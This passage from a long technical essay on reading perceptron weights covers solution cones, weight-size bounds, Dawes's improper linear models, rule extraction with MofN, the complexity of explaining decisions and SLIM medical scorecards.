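The procedure never computes the vector u, which appears only in the proof, and neither run ended on a multiple of it. If no set of weights fits all the examples, the corrections never stop. Bradley Efron proved that the weights then stay within fixed limits, but they keep changing, so their final values depend on when someone stops the training.

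### The cone of solutions

Each example puts one condition on the weights. For the two-of-three rule with a threshold of t, all eight conditions hold exactly when no single weight exceeds t and any two weights add up to more than t. Multiplying a solution (the weights and t) by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

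The cone includes very uneven weights. With a threshold of 100, the weights (1, 100, 100) implement the two-of-three rule, although the first referee has a hundredth of the weight of each of the others. Such solutions are not especially rare. With a threshold of 1 and each weight drawn at random between 0 and 1, a quarter of the draws give the two-of-three rule, and in half of those, one weight is less than half the threshold.

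In every solution, all the weights are positive, because a second approval must push the sum over the threshold, whichever referee gives it. More generally, if switching on an input ever changes the output from 0 to 1, its weight is positive in every solution. The decisions can also determine which of two weights is larger. Suppose the rule were "the first referee and at least one other". Approvals from the first and third referees would then be enough, but approvals from the second and third would not. This is possible only if the first weight is larger than the second. A reader who knows only the decisions can therefore often infer the signs of the weights and sometimes their order, but the ratios can still vary within limits.

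This freedom comes partly from the inputs being yes/no. If the referees could give partial approvals, the two trained perceptrons would sometimes disagree. For the input (1, 0.4, 0), the first run's perceptron has a sum of 1.4 against a threshold of 1 and accepts, while the second run's has a sum of 1.8 against a threshold of 2 and rejects. When inputs vary continuously, knowing the output for every possible input fixes the boundary between the two outputs, which determines the weights up to a common positive factor. No training set contains every possible input, though, so a cone of weights still fits the training data.

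### How tightly examples constrain the weights

A linear threshold function is a yes/no function that a single perceptron can compute. *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 14 such functions for two yes/no inputs, 104 for three, 1,882 for four and 94,572 for five. The totals for all yes/no functions of these inputs are 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. The infinitely many settings of three weights and a bias therefore produce only 104 different functions, each with its own cone of settings.

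The engineer Thomas Cover studied a more general version of this count. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered N patterns and a unit with d adjustable weights, including the bias. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign the patterns to two classes. If every d of the patterns are linearly independent, then the number of assignments that the unit can reproduce is

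C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to d − 1].

Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric result to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826. For eight patterns and four weights, the formula gives 128, half of the 256 assignments. The true number for three yes/no inputs is 104. The eight inputs are the corners of a cube, and some sets of four corners lie on a common plane, which breaks the independence condition.

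The formula also shows that a unit can fit half of all assignments whenever there are twice as many patterns as weights, so Cover described its capacity as two patterns per weight. In large units, the fraction that can be fitted drops sharply around this point. The approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of lecture notes, implies that a unit with 1,000 weights can fit about 99 per cent of random assignments of 1,900 patterns, but only about 1.5 per cent of those of 2,100.

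Cover called a pattern outside the training set ambiguous if two solutions classify it differently. His formula implies that, for large units trained on random labels, nearly every new pattern is ambiguous when there are up to two training patterns per weight. About half are ambiguous at three patterns per weight, and about a tenth at eleven. The different weights in the referee example all made the same decisions because the training set contained every possible input. With a smaller training set, solutions that agree on every training example can be different rules. Cover left out two influences that may reduce ambiguity in practice: real patterns of the same class often cluster together, and some training methods put the boundary midway between the classes.

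In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated what share of all weight vectors of a given length would classify a collection of random patterns correctly. With few patterns, two such vectors picked at random point in almost unrelated directions. As the number of patterns approaches two per weight, the share shrinks towards zero and the remaining vectors become increasingly similar. Examples can therefore determine the weights closely. But the labels in Gardner's calculation are random, so even nearly unique weights do not reflect an underlying rule.

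### How large the weights have to be

Multiplying all of a perceptron's weights and its bias by the same positive number leaves its decisions unchanged, so the absolute size of a weight means little. The ratios between weights matter more, and for some functions they have to be very large. For example, a perceptron can compare two three-digit binary numbers and output 1 if the first is larger, using the weights (4, 2, 1) for the digits of the first number, (−4, −2, −1) for those of the second, and a bias of 0. Each digit's weight has to be larger in size than the weights of all the lower digits combined, since 100 is larger than 011. With whole-number weights, the largest therefore has to at least double with every extra digit, which makes it roughly 2 to the power n/2 for n inputs in total.

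A reader could recognise the weights 4, 2 and 1 as place values, but weights of 10, 3 and 1, with −10, −3 and −1 for the second number, produce the same decisions.

Johan Håstad showed in *On the size of weights for threshold gates* (1994) that some functions need much larger weights. For n a power of 2, he constructed a function of n inputs whose whole-number weights must be around 2 to the power (n log₂ n)/2 − n. For 1,024 inputs, his theorem implies that every weight has more than 1,100 digits. No function needs weights much larger than this. If the inputs take the values −1 and +1, any linear threshold function of n inputs can be written with whole-number weights no larger than 2⁻ⁿ(n + 1)^((n+1)/2). For three inputs this bound is 2, so all 104 functions can be written with whole-number weights from −2 to 2.

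Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had discussed the size of weights in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). One example was parity, or whether an odd number of inputs are on. A perceptron can't compute parity from the raw inputs alone, but it can if it also receives an input for every combination, such as "the first and third are both on". With three referees, weights of 2 on each referee, −4 on each pair and 8 on all three together, with a bias of −1, give the right answer. One approval makes the sum 1, two make it −1 and three make it 1. Minsky and Papert proved that the weights must grow exponentially. If they are whole numbers, the weight on a combination of k inputs must be at least 2 to the power k − 1, which is over half a million for 20 inputs. The rule is still just "an odd number are on", so large weights with alternating signs are not evidence of a complicated rule.

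Replacing a trained perceptron's weights with the smallest whole numbers that make the same decisions would tidy it up. *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs* (Håstad, 2025) gives a method that shortens very long weights in a reasonable amount of time, but not necessarily to the smallest possible. The number of binary digits it leaves grows with the square of n, the number of inputs, although a number proportional to n log n is always enough. Some functions, like the two-of-three rule, have versions with very small weights, but Håstad does not currently see how to use this to find them.

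Checking whether two sets of weights produce the same decisions is hard in general. Håstad's argument uses inputs of −1 and +1. Suppose two perceptrons both have weights (6, 10, 12), but one has a bias of 1 and the other a bias of −1. Because the weights are even, every weighted sum is even, so the bias can affect the output only if the sum is exactly 0. That would require splitting 6, 10 and 12 into two groups with equal totals, which is impossible, so the two perceptrons are equivalent. With weights (6, 10, 16), a split exists because 6 + 10 = 16, and the perceptrons disagree on one pair of opposite inputs. For a long list of large numbers, no known method always determines quickly whether such a split exists. Checking equivalence is co-NP-complete.

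### Predictions from equal and random weights

The examples so far involve weights that give exactly the same decisions. In practice, people often accept predictions that are about equally accurate, which leaves even more freedom in choosing the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence of this from his field in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a linear model "proper" if its weights come from optimising the fit to data, and "improper" if someone chose them by a cruder method, such as making them all equal.

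Together with Bernard Corrigan, he had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several prediction tasks. They put all the inputs on a common scale and fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so that every input counted in the sensible direction. Only the sizes were random. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome:

| Task | Random weights, on average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
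|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis: 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades: 90 graduate students in Illinois, 10 measures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings: 111 graduate students in Oregon, 3 measures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses: 3 properties | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

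The fitted weights look best on the cases used to fit them. On new cases, equal weights did better than fitted ones for grades and faculty ratings, but clearly worse for the psychiatric diagnoses. Random weights did at least as well, on average, as the human judges in every task. The ellipse task shows that a model can predict well without matching the true rule. The experimenters had calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. This rule is not a weighted sum of the properties, but adding the three properties predicted its values almost perfectly.

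Dawes explained the results by what others had called a "flat maximum", which means that accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values. He noted that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y tend to rise together, the correlation is higher. Chance variation in small samples also distorts fitted weights. Dawes said they need 15 or 20 observations per input to do better than equal weights on new cases.

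A correlation of 0.80 still allows many different decisions. If both scores follow a normal distribution and a university admits everyone above the average, X + 2Y and 2X + Y will disagree on about one applicant in five. Two such models may be equally accurate overall, but the choice of weights still matters to an applicant whom one admits and the other rejects. Dawes's evidence shows that the sizes of the weights often matter little for average accuracy, which is a weaker equivalence than that of the two referee perceptrons.

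Researchers disagree about how far the result extends. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran larger competitions on real and synthetic data and favoured the simple weights. Later simulations with parameters closer to those of typical social-science data favoured keeping regression in most cases. According to the forecasting researcher Andreas Graefe, quoted in the blog post *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, fitted weights are useful with large, reliable data sets and few inputs, but of little value with small, noisy data sets and many inputs.

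Equal weights work only because someone has already chosen relevant inputs and the sign of each weight. One of Dawes's models predicted marital happiness by subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In a group of 42 couples, the difference was positive for 28 of the 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, points out that the weights are arbitrary but the choice of variables already contains some expertise, since Dawes could have picked the monthly rainfall in Nigeria. Dawes agreed that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. In models like his, most of the readable knowledge is in the names of the inputs and the signs of their weights. Mitchell's 8 detector lacks such informative inputs because it simply uses all the pixels. The suppressors in the previous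 section are another exception, because the right sign for a weight isn't obvious when its input has no relationship with the answer by itself.

### Making the solution unique

A defender of reading weights could blame the ambiguity on a crude learning rule, since other methods pick a single member of the cone. A support vector machine, for instance, finds the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Ridge regression and similar methods penalize large weights, which also singles out one solution. With these methods, the order of the examples does not affect the result.

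This works very well for the three referees, who again get equal weights. The maximum-margin solution is (2, 2, 2) with a bias of −3, up to a common factor. Swapping two referees leaves the two-of-three rule unchanged, so it must turn a maximum-margin solution into a maximum-margin solution. Since there is only one, its weights must be equal. The weights are still a signed tally of examples, in which the three inputs with two approvals each count +2 and the three with one approval each count −2. The tally now depends on the geometry of the examples instead of the history of mistakes, which makes it reproducible and easier to compare across training runs.

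The maximum-margin method chooses a unique set of weights, but when the data leave a question open, the choice can depend on how the inputs are coded. Suppose that two referees have always agreed, and the editor accepted a paper whenever both approved. With a bias of −1, any positive weights that add up to 2 fit these records, because the records include no disagreements. The method chooses (1, 1), which would reject a paper with only one approval. If the editor's software recorded the first referee's approvals as 2 instead of 1, the same method would choose weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The first referee's approval would then add 1.6 to the sum and the second's would add 0.4, so only the first referee's approval would be enough on its own to get a paper accepted.

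Other penalties divide the credit differently. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights is popular because it sets many weights to zero. In the original coding, this penalty is the same however the credit is divided between the two referees. In the second coding, it gives all the weight to the first. There may be good practical reasons for choosing one penalty over another. But the records are identical in every case, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1 and weights of 1.6 and 0.4 comes from the choice of penalty and the coding of the votes, not from the referees.

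## Turning a perceptron's weights into if-then rules

Since many sets of weights produce the same decisions, a reader might do better to ignore the weights and write down the decisions. This always works with yes/no inputs. The reader lists every combination of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 and joins them with "or". For the two-of-three perceptron, the list is 011, 101, 110 and 111. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* that the same construction describes any yes/no classifier exactly, but that the description can be exponentially long. A perceptron that outputs 1 when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on needs a list of 616,666 combinations, which is far too long to read.

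### Subset search

A shorter list leaves out inputs that make no difference. If the first two referees approve, the perceptron accepts the paper whatever the third thinks, so "the first and second approve" can replace both 110 and 111. Subset search, which several researchers used on trained networks around 1990, finds all such shorter rules. It tries single conditions first, then pairs, then larger sets, and keeps a set if it guarantees a sum above 0 whatever the other inputs are.

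Take the weights (1, 2, 2) and bias −2, which training produced when the examples came in reverse order. None of the weights is negative, so the least favourable case for any set of approvals is that all the other inputs are 0:

| Approvals in the set | Sum if nobody else approves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | Not enough |
| Second | 0 | Not enough |
| Third | 0 | Not enough |
| First and second | 1 | Rule |
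| First and third | 1 | Rule |
| Second and third | 2 | Rule |
| All three | 3 | Already covered |

The search yields three rules: accept if the first and second referees approve, if the first and third approve, or if the second and third approve. The weights (1, 1, 1) with bias −1 yield the same rules, so a reader cannot tell from the rules that the first referee had a smaller weight.

When an input has a negative weight, any rule that uses that input requires it to be off. The weights (−1, 1, 1) with bias 0 give the rules "second on and first off", "third on and first off" and "second and third on".

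In logic, a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees the output and from which none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. *Why this and not that?* (2025) connects prime implicants to the explanation of single decisions. A prime implicant that is true of a particular input is a sufficient reason for the decision on that input, meaning a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other values are. The shortest list of prime implicants that covers every case can explain the whole classifier.

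The shortest list of rules that reproduces a perceptron's decisions has to include every rule that subset search finds. When only the first and second referees approve, the rule naming those two is the only one that applies, so deleting it would change a decision. The same argument works for every other rule on the list, so shortening the list requires a different kind of rule.

### How long the list gets

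The three-referee example is small enough to hide how fast the list grows. If the perceptron requires at least M of N approvals, each set of M referees needs its own rule:

| Decision | Accepted combinations | Rules joined by "or" | Decision-diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| At least 5 of 9 | 256 | 126 | 25 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 616,666 | 184,756 | 110 |

Reading the last list at one rule per second would take more than two days, but the whole list can be replaced by one short sentence, "at least 10 of 20." This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Much of the length in the table therefore comes from the format, because rules made only of "and" and "or" have no operator for counting.

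A decision diagram is another compact format. It is a flowchart that tests one input at a time, and its paths can rejoin after they split. For "at least 10 of 20", each point in the chart records only how many referees have approved and how many have rejected so far. A path ends at ten approvals or eleven rejections. Before that, there can be 0 to 9 approvals and 0 to 10 rejections, so the chart has 10 × 11 = 110 points where it tests another input. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) notes that diagrams for such counting rules grow only with the square of the number of inputs.

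### When unequal weights defeat both formats

With unequal weights, the diagram has to track a running total instead of a count. If all weights are equal, the first ten referees can vote in 1,024 ways but produce only eleven totals, so most paths merge. Unequal weights can give different totals for most of those 1,024 ways, and then the paths may have to stay separate.

A perceptron whose weights differ greatly in size can still have a short rule. Suppose the weights are (1, −2, 4, −8, 16) and the bias is 0. Each weight is larger in size than all the earlier ones combined, so the last input that is on determines the output. The rule is a series of checks: if the fifth input is on, output 1; otherwise, if the fourth is on, output 0; and so on down to the first. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* discusses this function for any number of inputs. Its whole-number weights must grow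 exponentially, but the series of checks has only one line per input.

The difficult perceptrons lie between these extremes. Their inputs are too unequal for a simple count to work, and no input is strong enough to decide the output early. The chart then has to treat the remaining inputs differently for different running totals. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* constructs a series of weighted sums whose kth member needs at least 2ᵏ nodes, whatever the order in which the chart tests the inputs. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, put the upper limit for n inputs at around 2 to the power n/2. For 20 inputs that is manageable, since counting the possible cases gives at most about 3,000 nodes. For 256 inputs, 2 to the power n/2 has 39 digits.

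*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) built decision diagrams for a perceptron that had learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 by 16 pixels, using one diagram for each of several versions with weights rounded to different numbers of digits. The size of the diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits. Coarse rounding keeps the diagram smaller by making more totals coincide, but it also changes the weights, so the diagram may describe a slightly different classifier.

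No other language can give every perceptron a short description either, because there are too many linear threshold functions. Suppose a perceptron has n inputs, with its weights nudged so that all 2ⁿ input combinations give different sums. Now add one more input. When it is off, the perceptron decides as before, but when it is on, its weight shifts the threshold, which can land in any of 2ⁿ + 1 positions among the sums. Each position gives a different function, so every added input multiplies the number of functions by more than 2ⁿ. There are 104 functions of three inputs, so there must be at least 104 × 9 = 936 of four, which is about half the true number.

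By this argument, a perceptron with 324 inputs, the size of Mitchell's 8 detector, can compute more than 2^52,000 different functions, even if every pixel is pure black or white. Nearly all of them take more than 52,000 bits, or over 6,000 characters, to write down in any language. A perceptron trained on real images may well have a shorter description, since its function is not picked at random, but nothing in the perceptron's design guarantees one.

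### Extracting M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993) applied subset search to trained networks in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* and noticed that the long lists of rules often contained M-of-N rules written out in full. In one small example, four rules of three conditions each amount to "three of B, C, D and not-E". The search was also slow, since the number of sets to try doubles with every input. Earlier researchers had limited it to four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik therefore designed an algorithm called MofN that looks for M-of-N rules directly.

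They applied it to knowledge-based networks, which start out as a set of rules. An expert supplies rules such as "A holds if B and C hold", and a program turns each term into a unit and each condition into a strong weight. It also adds weak connections to other inputs, so that training can correct the expert's mistakes. Every unit computes a weighted sum as a perceptron does, but its output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. After training, MofN treats the units one by one:

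1. Cluster the weights. The algorithm starts with each weight in a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Average them. Every weight in a group takes the group's mean value.
3. Eliminate groups that do not matter. Some can never change whether the sum exceeds the threshold. Others could in theory, but no training example depends on them.
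4. Refit the biases. The earlier steps have disturbed the sums, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, with outputs that switch more sharply between 0 and 1.
5. Extract a rule from each unit. The rule compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify. Where five or fewer plain rules can replace a weighted one, the algorithm makes the replacement. Otherwise it leaves the weights in.

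*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) gives an example with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three inputs, A, C and F, have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1. Clustering and averaging set the three large weights to 6.1 and the four small ones to 1.1. The small weights add up to 4.4. Adding one large weight brings the total to 10.5, which is still below the threshold, while two large weights alone reach 12.2. The small weights can therefore never affect the output, and the third step removes them. This leaves the rule "6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9", which simplifies to "at least two of A, C and F".

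A unit with two important groups of conditions takes more words to describe. For example, if the threshold is 10, and four conditions have weight 5.1 while three others have weight 3.5, the last step produces three rules: at least two of the four must hold, or one of the four and two of the three, or all of the three.

The algorithm groups inputs by the size of their weights, which is not always a good guide to their roles. Given the referee weights (1, 2, 2), it would put the first referee in one group and the other two in another. The resulting rule would be "the second and third approve, or the first and at least one of the others approve". This rule is correct, but it hides that the three referees are interchangeable.

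### Tests on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. There were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long, and every position had four yes/no inputs, one for each possible base. The starting rules came from the biological literature and required such exact matches that they rejected every promoter, so they classified only half the sequences correctly. In the second problem, the network had to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. There were 1,000 examples and 21 textbook rules, which classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly.

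On sequences not used in training, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, with no statistically significant loss on either problem. For promoters, they were clearly more accurate than the rules from subset search and from three methods that learn or revise rules without a network. For gene boundaries, the two of those three methods that were tested did about as well as MofN.

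Even with a cap on its output, subset search extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for gene boundaries. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had supplied at the start. Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network with about 3,000 connections on all the examples, and MofN reduced it to nine rules, five of which still contained decimal weights. They called the rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network. They based this on the number of rules and conditions and on their own reading, and did not test whether other people could use the rules.

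The extracted rules described the network less reliably than their accuracy suggests. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for gene boundaries. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for gene boundaries. Someone trying to learn why the network makes mistakes would get little help from them.

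Towell and Shavlik suspected that extraction removes small weights that reflect accidental patterns in the training data. Tests on artificial problems with known rules supported this, since the extracted rules usually got every case right with fewer training examples than the network required. MofN is therefore a good way to obtain accurate rules, partly because it does not copy the network exactly.

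### The two assumptions behind MofN

MofN relies on the assumption that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. If a unit's output were 0.5, it would pass on half its weight, and a rule that treats its condition as either true or false would no longer describe the computation. This assumption always holds for a single perceptron with yes/no inputs. A designer can bring a network closer to it by making the units switch more sharply.

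The other assumption is that units keep the meanings they had in the rules used to build the network. For example, a unit called "minus-10", after a region of the promoter, takes its name from the biologists' rules, and the extracted rules reuse that name. If training had made the unit detect something else, the extracted rule would still describe the network's arithmetic correctly, but its name for the unit would be wrong. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings in their networks were usually quite stable. They also warned that meanings could shift a lot if the starting rules lacked a term the network needed, because training would then change an existing unit to fill the gap.

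How readable the result is therefore depends partly on what people put into the network before training. Towell and Shavlik said that MofN was limited to such networks, and that networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. The 8 detector is a single unit, so it has no intermediate terms to lose, but it also has no expert's rules that group related pixels and name the groups.

### Explaining one decision

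An author whose paper the perceptron has rejected may need only a sufficient reason for the decision, not the perceptron's whole policy. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that rejects papers by machine. One of their sample explanations is that the system rejected a paper because it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which was enough for rejection whatever its other features.

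Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's output takes little more than sorting. Suppose the weights are (4, −3, 2, 1), the bias is −1 and the input is (1, 0, 1, 1), so the sum is 6 and the output is 1. With no inputs known, the lowest possible sum is −4, which occurs when the second input is on and the others are off. Knowing that the first input is on raises this minimum by 4, to 0. Knowing that the second is off raises it by 3, to 3, which guarantees an output of 1. Knowing the third or fourth input would raise it by only 2 or 1. Each known value adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is known, so taking the largest amounts first always gives a smallest set.

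The same method works for the 8 detector, where it requires sorting 324 numbers. It also handles shades of grey, because the least favourable brightness of an unknown pixel is always 0 or 1. The method is guaranteed to find the shortest reason, but even that may be a list of a hundred pixels.

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons with decision trees, which are flowcharts whose paths never rejoin, and with multilayer perceptrons, which have further layers of units between the inputs and the output. For each kind of classifier, they asked how the time needed to answer a question grows with the classifier's size. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison from single decisions to all possible inputs. The last two rows of the table come from their work:

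| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse this decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason for this decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does this decision have a sufficient reason with at most k values? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
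| If some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Do the values of these inputs always settle the output? | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that always settles it? | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which usually makes a question practical to answer. For the other classes, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A "yes" to an NP-complete question has a proof that is quick to check, and so does a "no" to a coNP-complete one. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still, because these questions would probably remain difficult even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. The #P-complete questions involve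 counting solutions instead of finding one.

Judged by the third row, perceptrons are easier to explain than decision trees, a standard example of a readable model. The path from a tree's root to an answer gives a sufficient reason immediately, but a smaller one may exist that matches no single path, and finding it can take a long search. Even so, anyone can read a small tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, and this row supports their caution.

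Some questions about a single perceptron decision are hard to answer. Counting is hard when the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues show that it becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a close estimate is always feasible. Bassan and colleagues show that it is coNP-complete to decide whether an input is missing from every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A reader can quickly find one minimal sufficient reason but may not be able to go through them all. For example, when all twenty referees approve a paper that needs ten approvals, there are 184,756 such reasons.

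### Questions about every possible input

The last two rows of the table are about which inputs a perceptron ever needs. For example, a perceptron with weights (3, 5, 6, 7) and bias −10 never needs its first input, even though that input's weight is 3. The first input can change the output only when the other three contribute 8, 9 or 10, and no combination of 5, 6 and 7 adds up to any of these. The perceptron therefore computes "at least two of the last three". If the last weight were 8 instead of 7, the first input would matter, because the first and last weights together would exceed 10.

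Checking this is quick with four inputs. With hundreds of inputs and weights with many digits, it requires finding whether any subset of a long list of numbers has a total within a narrow range. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, from which Bassan and colleagues derive their hardness result for perceptrons. Adding layers does not put the question in a harder complexity class. The check is easy for decision trees because it only requires comparing pairs of endpoints.

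Bassan and colleagues also prove that every classifier whose output varies has exactly one minimal set of inputs that always determines the output. This set contains every input that can change the output. For the two-of-three rule, it contains all three referees, so it shows which votes the perceptron uses but not how it combines them. In their later *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Bassan, Huang and Katz point out that such sets often include nearly all the inputs, which makes them uninformative.

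They therefore relax the requirement and ask how often the known inputs settle the answer on average. Suppose each referee approves half the time, independently of the others, and someone draws at random two papers that agree on the known votes. The two papers get the same verdict 50 per cent of the time with no votes known, 62.5 per cent with one, 75 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three. Knowing more votes never lowers this average, but it can lower the figure for a single paper. If the first two referees approve and the third rejects, the paper is accepted, yet a reader who knows only the third vote would put the chance of acceptance at 25 per cent, down from 50 per cent with no votes known.

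Because the average never falls, one can remove inputs one at a time until no more can be removed. Bassan and colleagues show that this finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any classifier, including large neural networks, if a fixed data set stands in for all possible inputs. Finding a minimal set for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks. The polynomial-time method's guarantee covers only the cases in the data set, not unusual inputs missing from it.

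Calautti and colleagues study conditions that every accepted input must meet, such as "the first referee approves" in a journal where that referee has a veto. Checking such a condition is very easy for perceptrons and coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. A condition can require a feature to be on or off, or two features to be equal or different, and it can join such requirements with "and". No informative condition of this form exists for the two-of-three rule, because any one referee may reject an accepted paper and any two may agree or disagree. Calautti and colleagues left out "or" on purpose, because including it would make it possible to describe every classifier exactly, but with very long expressions.

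A perceptron's owner can always quickly compute a smallest sufficient reason to give a rejected author, but may be unable to state briefly when the perceptron accepts papers in general. This limit follows from the counts of rules and functions, which restrict how short an exact statement can be. The hardness results do not prove it, since a short answer can still take a long time to find.

### Correct rules that have no name

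One of the nine promoter rules requires at least two of three particular bases at given positions, and none of three unwanted kinds at others. A biologist can understand each part and check the rule against a sequence. But no ordinary word names this combination, and someone who agrees with Mitchell might say that the network has found a regularity but not a concept.

The lack of a word seems a weak reason for saying so. People often name M-of-N rules they find useful. The diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association defines a major depressive episode partly by the presence of at least five of nine listed symptoms. The rule would have picked out the same patients before anyone named that combination. It is usable because a doctor can remember it, apply it to a new patient and see what would change the diagnosis. "At least two of three referees approve" is usable for the same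 reasons, and would be even if the word "majority" did not exist.

A name alone does not make a rule a concept. If someone called the 8 detector's condition "eightish", nobody could apply the word to a new image without the list of weights and a calculator, and the word would not help them predict which smudge would make the detector misread an 8. Psychiatrists could adopt their nine-symptom rule because there were only nine symptoms and each already meant something to them. A rule with few, meaningful parts can count as a concept even without a name, but many perceptrons with hundreds of unequal weights do not meet those conditions.

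## Weights made to be read, and tests of people reading them

A designer can meet those conditions by restricting the perceptron before training. If it has only a few inputs with familiar names and its weights are small whole numbers, it becomes a scorecard that anyone can apply by hand. Doctors already rely on such cards, including CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Ustun and Rudin (2015) point out in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* that a panel of experts agreed on those points. Training can produce the same kind of card from data, however, and such cards are the strongest evidence against the claim that learned weights do not read as rules.

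### A card for sleep apnea

Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital on a screening test for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. They had 1,922 patient records, each with 33 yes/no features. Their method, called SLIM, produced a card that predicts apnea if the total exceeds 1:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
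| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

This card is a perceptron with five weights and a bias of −1. For men, any one of the first three rows is enough for a positive result. Women start at −6, so they need at least 8 points from the other rows. Age and hypertension are worth 4 points each, as is a body mass index of 40 or over, which scores on two rows. Any two of these three reach 8, but one of them plus a body mass index in the thirties reaches only 6, so for women the card applies the two-of-three rule from the first section.

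The hospital's doctors also put the card into words, and Ustun and Rudin printed the doctors' version. It is correct for men. For women, it predicts apnea only if the body mass index is 40 or over and the patient is also at least 60 or has hypertension. This leaves out women of 60 or over who have hypertension and a body mass index under 40, although the card gives them 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, a positive result. The doctors missed this case even though the card has only five lines, but anyone can find the error by redoing the sum.

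Replacing the card's −6 with −5 would not change any decision, so the card is not evidence that being female counts exactly one and a half times as much as having hypertension.

### How SLIM chooses the points

Whereas Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first set of weights that works, SLIM compares whole cards and looks for the one with the lowest value of

(share of training examples misclassified) + C₀ × (number of nonzero weights) + ε × (sum of the weights' absolute values).

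The weights must be whole numbers within a fixed range, here −10 to 10. C₀ is the penalty for each feature on the card. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature stays on the card only if it raises accuracy on the training examples by at least one percentage point. ε is so small that it only breaks ties, such as the one between the cards x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, where it makes SLIM choose the first.

SLIM limits the number of features by giving each one a switch that is 0 or 1. A feature's weight can differ from zero only if its switch is 1, so a limit of five features means the switches can add up to at most 5. The doctors asked for this limit so colleagues could understand the card quickly. They also wanted no more than 20 per cent of healthy patients to test positive, and no weight that contradicted medical knowledge, such as a negative one for hypertension. That last requirement also excludes any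 suppressor variable whose weight would have the wrong sign.

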